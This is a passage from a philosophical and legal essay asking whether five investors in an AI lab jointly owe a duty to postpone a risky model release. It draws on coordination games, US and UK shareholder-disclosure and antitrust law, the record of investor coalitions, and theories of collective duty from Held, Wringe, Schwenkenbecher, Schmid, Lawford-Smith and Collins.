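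| | C pays | C does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| B pays | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| B does not pay | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here B does better by not paying, whatever C does, because 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. The same is true of C, so neither pays, although both would be better off if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance doesn't help, because B would prefer to keep its money even if it were certain that C would pay. The two need something that changes the payoffs, such as a contract requiring an investor who doesn't pay to give $2 million to one who does. Each would then gain 1 if only one of them paid, so paying would be the better choice whatever the other did.

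B and C can reach the top left cell in both games, so they have the joint ability to secure the postponement in both. An investor that refuses in the assurance game can say that it had no reason to trust the other, though this excuse is weak if it never asked. In the prisoner's dilemma, its only excuse is that it hoped someone else would pay.

The payoffs include only the investors' own gains and losses. If B also counted the harm to outsiders, the value of postponement would rise above $6 million. If it rose above $8 million, B would do better to pay even alone, because half of that value would cover the $4 million. The prisoner's dilemma thus arises partly because the investors care so little about other people. Neither game applies to investors who would prefer the release to go ahead. They have no coordination problem, because each of them already prefers to refuse.

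Pinkert's *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* makes a further proposal that helps to tell such investors apart after the event. It starts from cases in which several agents together produce a bad outcome that none of them could have improved alone. Act consequentialism, the theory that an act is right if no alternative would have had better results, implies that each of them acts rightly. Pinkert adds a requirement of robustness, which is that an agent would also act well in certain other circumstances, for instance if the others were cooperating. An investor in the assurance game that refused only because the others did could meet this requirement, but one that would have let the others pay could not.

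### Disclosure rules and control groups

Some of the burden of supporting a resolution is legal. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026) note in *Coordinated Engagements* that investors who agree to act together to influence a company may count as a "group" and must then disclose their coordinated actions publicly. The law adds their holdings together, so ten investors with 1% each can exceed the 5% threshold.

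Investors who do not seek control of a company can normally file a short form instead of the long one. In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission narrowed this option. An investor that will support directors only if the company adopts a particular policy may now have to use the long form. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the world's largest asset managers, briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the change.

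These rules would be a modest burden for the five investors. Each holds more than 5%, so if the lab were listed, each would already be filing, and an agreement would mainly require them to disclose their plan. If the lab is private, the rules usually do not apply. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares in Anthropic, and these are probably exempt because the rules exclude non-voting stock. Disclosure rules therefore seldom prevent a lab's large backers from talking to each other. They deter large fund managers more, because those managers hold shares in thousands of companies and rely on the short form.

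The United Kingdom gives investors more freedom to talk to each other. Dimson and colleagues report that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British markets, has clarified that conversations between investors do not amount to "acting in concert". The European Union's markets regulator also keeps a list of activities that it does not count as acting in concert. In Britain, investors who do act in concert face a heavier consequence than disclosure. If they together hold 30% or more of the votes and one of them buys more shares, they may have to offer to buy out the other shareholders. The Takeover Panel, which applies this rule, does not normally treat a joint vote on a particular resolution as acting in concert, but it may do so when the investors seek control of the board. The labs discussed so far are all American, so the British rules mainly show that a legal system can allow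 joint votes while still regulating takeovers.

Under Delaware law, a controlling stockholder owes duties to the company and its other stockholders, and several minority holders can together count as a controlling stockholder. In *Sheldon v. Pinto Technology Ventures* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that minority holders form a control group only if an agreement or other legally significant connection binds them to work towards a shared goal, and that having the same interests is not enough. The court found no control group in that case, even though the venture capital funds together held about 60% of the company.

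In March 2025, Delaware amended its corporate code to define a control group as two or more persons who, because of an agreement, arrangement or understanding between them, together meet the test for a controlling stockholder. They meet it if they hold a majority of the votes in director elections or have the right to choose most of the directors. A third of the votes is enough only if they also have managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority holder's. The amendment also protects controlling stockholders from paying damages for carelessness alone.

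If the votes in the five-investor case also elect the directors, A and B could become a control group by agreeing to vote together, because they have 55 votes. They would then have a controller's duties but still be five votes short of a postponement. An agreement limited to one resolution might not make them a control group, since it would not give them control over elections. Even if it did, investors who give up income to prevent a disaster are unlikely to breach a controller's main duty, the duty of loyalty, which forbids controllers to enrich themselves at the company's expense. The risk of a breach is greater for an investor that runs a competing AI business, because a delay would benefit that business and other stockholders could argue that safety was a pretext.

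### The coal case

Antitrust law could make coordination far more expensive. Eleven states led by Texas sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, they alleged that the three asset managers had used their combined shareholdings in coal producers to reduce coal output. The states sued under the Clayton Act, which restricts buying and using shares to lessen competition, and the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade.

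In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, ruling only that the states had alleged enough to continue, not that the managers had broken the law. The states had no written agreement to show him. *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists the conduct that the court accepted as signs of coordination: the managers had joined climate initiatives, made parallel public commitments, met with the coal companies' management and voted alike on disclosure. The court also cited the managers' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as a factor suggesting an agreement.

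BlackRock called the theory that coal companies had conspired with their own shareholders "absurd", and State Street denied any collusion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025). Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay $29.5 million and to follow "passivity commitments" in managing its American funds for five years. Under these commitments, it may not urge any company to take a particular course to cut carbon emissions or threaten to sell shares to change a company's conduct. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) describes the ban on using divestment this way as the most notable term.

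In March 2026 the other two managers asked the court to throw out much of the case, arguing that claims based on electricity buyers were too far removed from coal, as Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* reports. The states opposed the request in April.

An agreement to postpone an AI model resembles the alleged coal scheme in that investors would use their shares to keep a product off the market. The other main element of the coal suit is that the investors had large stakes in several competing producers, and their alleged agreement reduced output across a market. The five-investor case lacks this element because it involves a single lab, and a company's owners may ordinarily decide that it should release a product later.

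Some of the largest backers of AI labs are closer to the coal case than the invented investors are. Microsoft owns stock in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and sells its own models. If the two companies agreed to press Anthropic for a delay, a rival or a state could say that they were protecting their other interests. The antitrust risk would be greater if investors tried to slow several labs at once, although that might be the safest course if delaying one lab would let another release first.

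The suit also shows that investors who join the same initiative and vote alike may face years of litigation even if they never write to each other. For a financial investor with a stake in one lab and no competing business, the cost of supporting a postponement is probably still moderate. For a technology company with a rival product, the claim that the cost is moderate needs a separate argument.

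### The record of coordinated engagement

Investors have often acted together despite these costs. Altiorem's *A blueprint for best practice in investor collaborations* (2026) describes how such efforts have proliferated since 2006, when the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network, set up a platform for them. Dimson and colleagues analysed 31 projects that began between 2007 and 2015 and were coordinated by PRI staff. In each, investors privately approached a list of companies about an environmental or social matter, such as corruption, carbon disclosure or the treatment of employees. The projects involved 960 listed companies and 224 investment organisations from 24 countries. On average, an engagement involved 26 investors and lasted about two years.

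The PRI recorded outcomes for 1,077 engagements, and the company met the project's goals in 52.7% of them. An earlier study of environmental and social engagements by the same researchers found that collaborative engagements succeeded 45.2% of the time and those by a single investor 2.8% of the time. Investors may join forces on more promising cases, which would explain part of that gap, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

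The researchers' main finding is that having a lead investor raised the success rate by 23% to 31%, after allowing for differences between the companies and between the groups of investors. In 15 projects, one or more lead investors directed the work while the rest supported them. In the other 16, all the investors had equal responsibility. The PRI's staff chose the structure, so the result does not simply reflect keen investors volunteering to lead the easy projects. But the staff did not choose at random, since every project before 2010 lacked a leader and nearly every project from June 2012 had one. Dimson and colleagues examined whether investors had just become better with practice and thought it unlikely.

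Both coordination problems help to explain why leaders matter. In the economist Benjamin Hermalin's theory of leadership, which the study tests, a well-informed member can persuade others to follow by visibly committing effort of her own. Her commitment gives the others the assurance they lack in the first game. Leaders also tended to hold larger stakes in the company, which gave them more reason to pay even if others did not. Success was more likely when the lead investor came from the company's own country, and so probably knew more about it. In the five-investor case, A has the largest stake and would be the natural leader.

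The study is weaker evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because the PRI's staff took on the work of research, coordination and monitoring. It shows what investors can do when a third party does much of that work for them. Even with this help, only 224 of the 1,733 members in the sample, or 13%, joined any of the projects. Those who led successful efforts also benefited, as more money flowed into their funds in the following years.

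The goals were also fairly modest. Many projects counted an engagement as a success if the company's score for its policies, practices or disclosure rose. Success rates varied from zero in a project on forest disclosure to 100% in one on climate lobbying. Companies that faced engagements with a leader later earned higher returns, so the investors were seldom asking them to give up profits. A request to postpone a profitable model would be harder to win. A success rate of about half gives some support to the claim that unorganised investors can learn to act together, but it is not a good estimate of how often they could delay a release.

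### Climate Action 100+ and AI

Climate Action 100+ tested investors' willingness to make larger demands. It began in December 2017 with 225 investors who pressed the biggest corporate emitters of greenhouse gases to disclose and reduce their emissions. By 2023 it had about 700 members managing some $68 trillion. In June of that year it started a second phase, which shifted its emphasis from disclosure toward carrying out plans to cut emissions.

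Several of the largest members left in early 2024, including the asset management arms of State Street and JPMorgan and the bond manager Pimco. BlackRock withdrew its American business but kept its international arm as the member. State Street said the initiative's second phase conflicted with its independent approach to voting, and BlackRock cited legal considerations. Republican politicians had been attacking the initiative as a cartel, and the plaintiffs in the coal suit later used membership as evidence of an agreement. Most members stayed, but the departures removed some of the biggest blocks of votes.

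This history fits the assurance game well, and it shows that investors can lose joint ability without any change in who owns which shares. A coalition that took years to build lost several of its strongest members within weeks, after both the demands on members and the legal risk had risen. Vanguard's settlement goes further by requiring the firm to leave the PRI, the network behind the best evidence that coordination works.

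Since 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation, has coordinated a group of investors who press technology companies to adopt and publish principles for ethical AI. This aim is modest, like those of the PRI projects. No public coalition of investors appears to have asked a leading lab to postpone a model, so the record contains no direct test of premise 1.

### The return of Sam Altman

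OpenAI's investors once acted together quickly and effectively. On November 17, 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The investors had no votes to reverse the decision, but Microsoft, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and others pressed for his return, and some investors considered suing the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

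Investors with no formal power and no procedure for making decisions together had helped to overturn a decision by the board that legally controlled the lab. They came close to meeting Pinkert's conditions at once, because one plan, bringing Altman back, stood out. How much they contributed is unclear. The employees' threat might have been enough without them, but Microsoft's promise to hire anyone who left made it more credible.

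The episode is much weaker evidence that investors would coordinate on restraint. Altman's dismissal threatened the value of the investors' stakes, so they had little temptation to leave the work to others, and the outcome they sought weakened a board that existed partly to put safety above profit. The employees also had a financial interest, since Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Investors who tried to postpone a lucrative release would need comparable pressure, and employees who own shares might well oppose them.

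## Collective duty: whether an unorganised group can owe anything

Even if investors can restrain a lab together, they may not have a duty to do so. According to premise 2, people who can together prevent grave harm with moderate sacrifice have a collective duty to do so, even if they are unorganised. Few people would deny that a fire department has such a duty, but a fire department has a chief, a budget and a procedure for sending out engines. The five investors have no comparable organisation until one of them contacts the others. Philosophers disagree about whether an unorganised group can owe anything, and about whether the duty, if there is one, belongs to the group, to the members jointly or to each member separately.

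### Held's subway car

The philosopher Virginia Held opened the modern debate with a 1970 paper. She imagines seven strangers in a subway car. Over five minutes, the second smallest beats and strangles the smallest to death in full view of the other five, who do nothing. None of the five could have subdued the attacker alone, but two or more of them almost certainly could have without serious injury. Held thinks we would consider the five responsible for failing to act as a group.

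She chose the details to remove the usual excuses. Any reasonable passenger wants the attack to stop and can see that someone must hold the attacker down. It hardly matters who takes the arms and who takes the legs. The passengers also know what they are watching, which Held requires because she thinks people are responsible for an act only if they are aware of its nature. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, recounts her illustration that someone who throws a bomb into a house is responsible for the death of the person inside, even if he thought the house was empty, but someone who rings a doorbell that a stranger has secretly wired to a bomb is not responsible for the resulting death.

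When the right action is unclear, Held instead claims that the people present may not be to blame for failing to do what an organised group ought to have done, but may still be to blame for not organising themselves into a group that could decide.

Both claims concern responsibility after the event, whereas premise 2 concerns a duty beforehand. But it would be unfair to blame people for failing to do something they had no duty to do, so if Held is right about the passengers, they had a duty to stop the attack.

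Her claim about obvious cases fits the five-investor case as it stands. All five know of the risk, postponing the release would remove most of it, and the contract specifies the resolution they need to pass. Real investors are more likely to disagree about the remedy. Suppose a resolution with 60 votes could make the lab postpone the release for three months, submit the model to an outside test, or release it only to a few customers. A and D, with 45 votes between them, favour the postponement; B and E, with 35, favour the test; and C, with 20, favours the limited release. If each investor votes only for its favourite, all three resolutions fail, although every investor prefers any of them to an unrestricted release.

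These investors plainly ought to have settled on some plan, though it would be odd to say that they had a duty to order the outside test in particular. Held's claim about unclear cases captures this. They needed a way to choose, which could have been as simple as agreeing to support whichever plan had the most votes. The postponement would then have passed with all 100.

The investors might also disagree about whether a delay would reduce the danger at all. B and E, for example, might believe that it would let a less careful lab release a similar model first. In that case, Held's claim supports only a duty to set up a way of deciding, and the investors might reasonably decide to let the release go ahead. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible when both the danger and the remedy are clear.

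The philosopher Stanley Bates objected that all the groups in Held's thought experiments already have at least an informal way of deciding, since their members can discuss what to do (reported in Petersson, 2007, *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*). If so, her examples do not show that a wholly unorganised set of people can have a duty. But even if only groups whose members can discuss what to do can have duties, the investors could still have one, because they can talk to one another at least as easily as Held's passengers could.

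### The agency objection

The main argument against premise 2 has three steps.

1. Only agents can have duties.
2. An unstructured group is not an agent.
3. Therefore an unstructured group has no duties.

One reason for accepting step 1 is the principle that "ought" implies "can". We normally judge what someone can do by asking whether they would succeed if they tried. Holly Lawford-Smith, who defends the objection, points out that this test is hard to apply to a group such as "university students", because it is unclear what it would mean for the group to try. A single student or a students' union can try to do something, but the set of all students has no will of its own.

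Another reason is that a duty seems to need an addressee, someone who could change their decisions on learning of it. An unstructured group "doesn't have a phone number", as Schmid (2017) puts it in *Holding Random Collections Collectively Responsible*. Infants and animals seem to have no duties because they cannot weigh reasons for and against an action, and an unstructured group cannot do this either.

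Step 2 depends on what it takes to be an agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require a group to have something like beliefs and goals, to be rational and to act on the world, and to do all this dependably. Lawford-Smith requires only that someone set common goals and a procedure for assigning tasks, that at least two people intend to let these guide their decisions, and that someone then assign the tasks. The five investors do not meet even these conditions at the start. But if A proposes a plan for postponing the release, and B and C agree to be guided by it, the three of them probably do. By Lawford-Smith's definition, the investors may be able to form an agent that can have duties just by exchanging a few letters.

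Because the three steps form a valid argument, a defender of premise 2 must either reject one of the first two steps or accept the conclusion and show that the members can share a duty that the group itself does not have.

### A group's duty with demands on its members

Bill Wringe rejects step 1. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, he argues that "ought implies can" requires only that the group be able to become an agent. Someone who owes money but has none at hand still has a duty to repay it if she can go to the bank. Similarly, the five investors may have a duty to postpone the release if they can first organise themselves.

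A critic might reply that organising is itself an action, so a group would have to be an agent already to become one. Wringe answers that no group agent could then come into existence. Companies do come into existence, through the acts of individual founders.

Wringe accepts that a duty needs an addressee but denies that the addressee must be the one who has the duty. Suppose young children at the theatre ought not to make a lot of noise. That demand is addressed to their parents, whose own duty is to keep the children reasonably quiet. Wringe also uses the example of Germany in 1945. One might think that the German people had a duty to bring Nazi leaders to justice, although there was no German state to do it. No individual German could hold anyone legally liable, but individuals could help to build a legal system that would. Likewise, no investor can postpone the release alone, but if the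 five have a duty to do so, that duty might require A to write to the others and C to reply.

The theatre example shows that demands can pass from one party to another, but it does not show that the first party had a duty to begin with. A sceptic can say that only the parents have a duty and that "children ought to be quiet" is a short way of describing it. The sceptic can treat "the investors ought to postpone the release" in the same way.

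In *Collective Obligations*, Wringe gives a positive argument for collective duties. Two people share an office whose roof begins to collapse, and they can warn the right person only by email. One can describe the damage but cannot use email, while the other can use email but knows nothing about roofs. Wringe thinks the two have a shared duty to send the warning, and that this explains why one ought to dictate and the other to type. If they swapped skills, they would swap tasks too, but their shared duty would stay the same, so he concludes that it is more basic than their individual ones.

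The five-investor case has the same structure. If A and E exchanged holdings, E would have 30 votes and become the natural investor to approach the others, but the five still ought to postpone the release. Both cases could instead be explained by each person having a basic duty to cooperate with others in preventing harm, with what this requires depending on their skills or votes. Wringe replies that this reverses the way people think, since someone in the office would naturally see the roof as "our" problem from the start, rather than as her own problem for which she must find a helper. That seems right about two colleagues under a collapsing roof, but it is less convincing about investment firms, whose managers are likely to think of their own firm's position first.

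Wringe also states how a group's duty gives its members duties. For any set of actions by which the members would together do what the group ought to do, a member has a duty to perform her part if the others are doing theirs, are reasonably likely to, or would become likely to once she did hers. She has no such duty if her act would make the group less likely to succeed. The duty is *pro tanto*, meaning that weightier considerations can override it.

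A, C and E together have exactly 60 votes, so if C and E are likely to support the resolution, A has a duty to support it. If nobody else would support it whatever A did, A has no duty to cast a futile vote. In an intermediate case, B and C are undecided but would probably agree if A wrote to them. If writing counts as part of what A contributes, A has a duty both to write and to vote in favour. The principle therefore answers the objection that a group's duty gives its members nothing to do.

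Each investor may lack a clear answer about what to do, since six different trios can pass the resolution and the investors may not know which is most likely to form. Wringe distinguishes between being unsure what one's duties are and having a duty with no definite content. He sees no problem in the first, because people in complicated situations often have to work out what they ought to do. Investors are used to such work and employ analysts who could find out which of the others might agree.

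### Duties that people hold jointly

Anne Schwenkenbecher accepts that only agents can have duties and that unstructured groups are not agents, but she defends something close to premise 2 by placing the duty on the individuals jointly. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher 2013) describes five passers-by who witness a car accident. Two secure the site, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull the driver from the car and give first aid. None of them could have saved him alone. She compares their joint action to a dance, which two people perform together without forming a new agent. If the dancers had a duty to dance, they would hold it jointly.

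On this view, the passengers in the subway car failed as individuals to fulfil a duty they held jointly, so Held was wrong to attribute the failure to the group. The same would be true of the five investors. Each would share a duty to postpone the release, even though none could owe the postponement alone.

People can hold a joint duty only if they can act jointly, which requires a common goal and the belief that the others will contribute. Schwenkenbecher imagines five million people in rich countries who use less energy. They act jointly if they belong to a campaign and see each reduction as a contribution to its goal. If each of them instead acts on a private conviction without thinking of the rest, the fall in emissions is only the sum of their separate actions. She doubts that all of humanity can act jointly at present, and so rejects Wringe's suggestion that humanity has a collective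 duty to meet everyone's basic needs. This disagreement has little bearing on five firms with a common contract, though it might matter for the thousands of people who buy a lab's shares on a stock exchange.

A joint duty differs from several individual duties to cooperate most clearly in what it requires. A joint duty to postpone the release requires the investors together to postpone it, while an individual duty to cooperate covers only an investor's own conduct, such as making an offer or keeping a promise. Schwenkenbecher's *Joint Moral Duties* (2014) compares the two accounts and favours joint duties.

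Two tenants who sign the same lease can owe the rent jointly, so two parties can share an obligation without forming a company. But one tenant can usually pay the whole rent if the other does not, whereas no single investor can supply 60 votes. The lease example therefore does not settle the disputed question of whether parties can share an obligation that none of them could meet alone.

Gunnar Björnsson proposes that people share such an obligation when, roughly, the result would come about in a normal way if each of them cared about what was at stake as much as others can properly demand. The test concerns how much the members care, so the group need not have a mind of its own.

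In the prisoner's dilemma between B and C, neither spends $4 million on trying to win A over. Each would do so, even alone, if proper concern for outsiders raised the value it placed on the postponement from $6 million to more than $8 million. In the assurance game, B supports the resolution only if it is more than two thirds sure that C will. If B valued the postponement at $20 million, it would need to be only 20% sure, because a 20% chance of $20 million is worth the $4 million that support costs. In both games the investors fail because they care too little, so on Björnsson's account they plausibly share an obligation to postpone the release. If lost messages were the only obstacle, greater concern might not have helped, and the case for an obligation would be weaker.

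On this account, much of the dispute becomes one about how much concern for outsiders can be demanded of a firm that manages other people's money. A critic who thinks investors owe outsiders very little will find few shared obligations. But that disagreement is about how strong investors' duties are, and it would arise even if one investor controlled the lab alone.

In a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Social Ontology*, Olle Blomberg argues that several people can have a single duty because each of them can reason about what they ought to do together. His example is two rescuers who can save a drowning man only if both swim out. If each asks "What should I do, given what the other will do?", a rescuer who expects the other to stay on the beach has reason to stay too, and if both expect this, the man drowns. If each instead asks "What should we do?", the answer is that both should swim out,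 and each can see her own part.

B and C could reason in the same way in the assurance game. Each gains $2 million if both support the resolution and nothing if both refuse, so they would see at once that both should support it. This reasoning does not guarantee success, because an investor that asks what "we" should do can still lose $4 million if its partner does not. But it explains how a duty could guide several agents without a group mind to receive it, since each investor can understand the shared duty and work out its own part.

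### Knowing that the duty is ours

Schmid rejects step 2 because he thinks some random collections of people are agents of a kind even before they organise.

Schmid begins with a difficulty in Held's view that if the passengers are responsible for failing to act, then each of them is, although perhaps to different degrees. He asks what action each of them failed to perform. In his version the attacker is much stronger than any single passenger, so nobody has a duty to step in alone, and nobody can be responsible for failing to subdue the attacker alone, since that is impossible. Each passenger could have tried to gather the others, but failing to do that is an individual failure, and it leaves out the main failure, which is that nobody rescued the victim.

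Schmid also imagines a passenger who calls on the others for help, tries to catch their eye and gets no response. She has done nothing wrong, but she still belongs to the group that failed to act, because the passengers ought to have acted together with her. He concludes that responsibility for the failure is more than the sum of the individual failures.

Schmid argues that a special kind of knowledge makes the failure the passengers' own. The physicist Ernst Mach once boarded a bus and saw a shabbily dressed man, not realising that he was looking into a mirror. Schmid changes the story so that the man in the mirror is rudely blocking an elderly passenger's way. Mach knows that the man is acting wrongly, but not that he himself is the man. In a similar version of the subway case, the passengers see an attack reflected in the windows of an unlit train running alongside theirs. They are outraged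 that the people they see do nothing, and know that those people ought to act, but don't realise that they are looking at themselves.

Investors could easily make a similar mistake. The research department of one of the five might complain in a published report that the lab's owners are ignoring the risk, without anyone there concluding that the firm should contact the other owners. On Schmid's account, the five have a collective duty only if they know together, or should have known together, that they are the ones who ought to act.

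This condition includes joint attention, which means that they are openly aware of the problem together. In the five-investor case, all five know of the risk, but each may not know that the others know. If the lab had sent each of them a confidential risk assessment, each might think that no other investor had seen it. If the lab instead presented the assessment to all five at a meeting, each would know that the others knew.

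Schmid's condition explains why shared information matters so much, but it is less clear that shared information turns a set of people into an agent. Five investors could all think "we ought to stop this" and still have no way of choosing a plan. A sceptic can agree that individuals have stronger duties once they share this knowledge, but deny that they form an agent. The account is also difficult to apply to investors because Schmid has in mind a direct awareness of oneself as part of a "we", which passengers can have and a corporation perhaps cannot. One could instead consider what each firm's decision-makers know, but then the condition would depend on managers' knowledge and be less closely connected to self-awareness.

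### Replacing the group's duty with individual duties

Lawford-Smith thinks talk of unorganised groups' duties is at best superfluous and at worst misleading. She allows it as shorthand for individual duties in two kinds of case. In the first, everyone's contribution is necessary. When a supermarket will abolish plastic bags only if no customer complains, "the customers ought not to complain" just means that each customer ought not to complain. In the second, every contribution does some good. Each donation for mosquito nets prevents a little more malaria, so "people ought to donate" can mean that each person ought to donate.

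In other cases such statements may not guide anyone's actions. Suppose it takes three people to push-start a car, and your two friends dislike the driver and refuse to help. You have no duty to push alone, since you couldn't move the car. At most you have a conditional duty to push if they do.

With a threshold of 60 votes, the five-investor case resembles the car, except that the resolution can pass without some of the investors. It would resemble the plastic bags if the resolution needed 95 votes, because every investor would then have to support it. The claim that the five ought to postpone the release does not by itself settle how D should vote when A and B have already refused and C and E are undecided. Even if C, D and E all support the resolution, they have only 45 votes.

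Lawford-Smith regards Held's subway car as one of the hardest cases for her view, because people who share the same values and can see what needs doing may reliably act together without a leader. One possible reply is that social norms and common knowledge already organise them, which would make them a group agent. She has more confidence in the reply that responsiveness belongs to individuals. A student who sees others painting signs for a protest picks up the finished ones and fixes them to sticks, without anyone telling her to. Her conduct makes sense even if "the students" have no duty. Lawford-Smith proposes instead that individuals ought to be responsive to one another and help build groups that can act. Once such a group exists, it can have duties of its own.

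She supports this with an example. On each of a hundred days, a different person drops litter into a small lake, thinking that nobody else does, and by the last day the pollution has killed all the fish. If the hundred people are together responsible for killing the fish, they must together have had a duty not to kill them. She asks what could have had that duty, since there were only individuals, each of whom is to blame for littering.

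This verdict seems right for the lake, but it does little to settle the investors' case. Schmid and Schwenkenbecher could agree that the litterers had no collective duty, because they did not know about one another and had no common goal. The five investors do know who the others are and what would happen if they voted together, and both philosophers base collective duties on this kind of knowledge.

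Lawford-Smith admits that her view is unsatisfying when bystanders let someone die. We want to say that they could have saved him together and ought to have done so. She can say only that each of them failed to take certain steps, such as signalling to the others, which seems to miss the main point. She does not even call the victim's suffering "avoidable", because no agent had control over it. She keeps her view because she does not think that dissatisfaction justifies saying something false.

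The drawback may be smaller than she thinks. A harm may count as avoidable as long as people were jointly able to prevent it, and Collins allows that unorganised groups can have abilities even though she denies that they can have duties. If the five investors could have passed the resolution through actions open to them, the harm was avoidable in a clear sense. Someone who holds that only individuals have duties can say this without contradiction.

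The loss of the collective duty itself is harder to make up for. Suppose A and B had each promised a court, for good reasons unconnected with the lab, to abstain from all votes that month, and these promises outweighed their reasons to support the resolution. C, D and E vote in favour, but their 45 votes are too few to pass it. Every investor has done what it ought to do, so on Lawford-Smith's view no duty has gone unfulfilled. Wringe's account allows us to say that the five together failed to do something they owed. The philosopher David Copp has described similar cases, in which a committee fails in its obligations although none of its members fails in theirs.

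It is unclear how much this question matters. Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that people who could have helped prevent a harm may appropriately feel a kind of collective regret. He thinks this can be true even if no existing agent could have prevented the harm, as long as those people could have formed one that would have. C might feel such regret about the failed resolution even though it voted in favour. Lawford-Smith would agree that C has reason to be sorry about what happened, but not that C belongs to a group that failed in its duty.

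### How investors differ from strangers on a train

The subway passengers have one clear advantage over the investors. Any two of them can stop the attacker, so 26 of the 32 combinations of acting and not acting would succeed, while only 12 of the 32 combinations of votes postpone the release. In most other respects the investors are better placed to act together, and those advantages weaken the agency objection.

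The five investors are few and easy to identify, but it is often hard to say who belongs to a group that failed to act. Petersson considers a victim trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted. In a purely causal sense, every pair of people who did not lift it is equally involved in his death, including pairs who knew nothing about it. Identifying the relevant people requires some further fact. In the subway case, that fact is their presence in the car. In the five-investor case, it is the contract, which gives only these five firms the power to demand a postponement.

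Investors in the same company also have repeated contact. They receive the same reports and may meet several times a year, whereas the passengers have five minutes and will probably never see one another again. An investor that breaks its word can expect the others to remember at the next vote. Repeated contact also helps investors establish the shared knowledge that Schmid requires, and makes it harder for any of them to claim they didn't know what the others thought.

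The most important difference between the investors and strangers on a train is that the investors can sign a contract to vote together. If the contract sets a common goal and assigns tasks, the group also meets Lawford-Smith's conditions for an agent. The five investors could therefore become a group agent within days. Step 2 of the agency objection is still true of them until they sign, but it is hard to see why the lack of a contract they could sign so quickly should decide whether anyone owes the public anything.

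But Held's passengers can see the victim, while the investors have to rely on an estimate of how likely a model is to cause harm, and the lab that produced the estimate may have an interest in a low figure. Held's claim about obvious cases therefore fits the investors less well, even when they are much better organised than her passengers. For many real investors, premise 2 may support at most a duty to find out together how serious the risk is and to set up a way of deciding what to do about it.

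### Where the views give different verdicts

The table applies four of the views to two versions of the five-investor case. In both versions, nobody proposes the resolution and the lab releases the model.

| View | All five openly know of the risk | Each knows of the risk but wrongly thinks the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Wringe | The group fails in its duty, and its members fail to do their parts | The group still has the duty if it could have organised itself |
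| Schwenkenbecher | The five fail in a duty that they hold jointly | They have a joint duty only if they were capable of joint action |
| Schmid | The five fail together, and each also fails individually | They fail together only if they should have known together; each should have told the others |
| Lawford-Smith | Each fails in its own duty to help the five organise | Each fails in its own duty if it could reasonably have told the others |

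If all five investors openly knew of the risk, all four views imply that at least one of them should have approached the others, and that the others should have responded. The philosophers disagree about how to describe the failure and about why each investor had to act. Wringe and Lawford-Smith both conclude that A had a duty to write a letter, but Wringe derives it from the duty of the group, while Lawford-Smith derives it from the good that an organised group could do.

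The views can differ when the investors do not know what the others know. Schmid may find no collective failure, whereas Wringe may find one because the five could have organised themselves. Even so, both would probably tell A to share what it knew. The views differ more sharply when every investor does its part and the release still goes ahead, as with the promises to abstain, because only someone who believes in a collective duty can then say that a duty was not met.

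Premise 2 as it stands is therefore open to reasonable doubt, since it depends on rejecting or avoiding the agency objection. Schwenkenbecher's version is the easiest to defend for investors, because it keeps the principle that only agents have duties and requires joint action only from those capable of it. A reader who rejects even this version can replace premises 2 and 3 with the single claim that when several agents could together prevent grave harm at moderate sacrifice, each ought to take reasonable steps towards doing so. Lawford-Smith could accept this claim, and it still applies to all five investors.

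Replacing the joint duty with individual duties changes what the people at risk can demand. If the five investors have a joint duty to postpone the release, those people can demand the postponement itself. If each investor has only a duty of its own, the people at risk can demand only that each make a reasonable effort, which an investor may do even if the release goes ahead.

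## The duty to organise: what it asks of each investor

According to Premise 3, when a group ought to act, each member ought to take the steps open to it. How much each member must do depends on which steps count. If the only step open to D, which holds 15 of the 100 votes, is to vote for the postponement, D has to do little, because its vote changes nothing unless others supply at least 45 more. If D must also try to win those votes, it has real work to do, and it may reasonably ask how much and when it can stop. We assume for now that the other investors are open to persuasion.

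Stephanie Collins gives the most detailed account of such steps. She denies that unorganised groups can have duties, so she cannot accept premise 3 as it stands, but she argues on different grounds that each member has a similar duty.

### Combinations, coalitions and collectives

In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of her book *Group Duties*, Collins sorts groups into three kinds. A collective, her term for a group agent, operates its decision-making procedure more or less rationally and can take moral considerations into account. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and are disposed to work together to achieve it. Any other set of agents is a combination. The British state is a collective, conservatives are a coalition, and the people in a pub are a combination.

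Collectives can be small and brief. Three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on where to have lunch probably form one. Collins gives three conditions for a procedure to unite its members in this way:

1. Each member has a commitment, perhaps a tacit one, to abide by the results.
2. The procedure draws on what the members say and do, but it works differently from any member's private deliberation, and its result is more than a list of their separate decisions.
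3. The members carry out the group's decisions by acting on its behalf.

A friend who would rather have sushi meets all three if she joins the discussion and then walks to the burger place because the group has chosen burgers.

The members of a coalition must all have the same goal. Collins doesn't count bankers as a coalition, since each may want only their own bank to survive. Two tennis players who each want to win don't share a goal either, though they do if both just want to play.

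### Why Collins gives duties only to collectives

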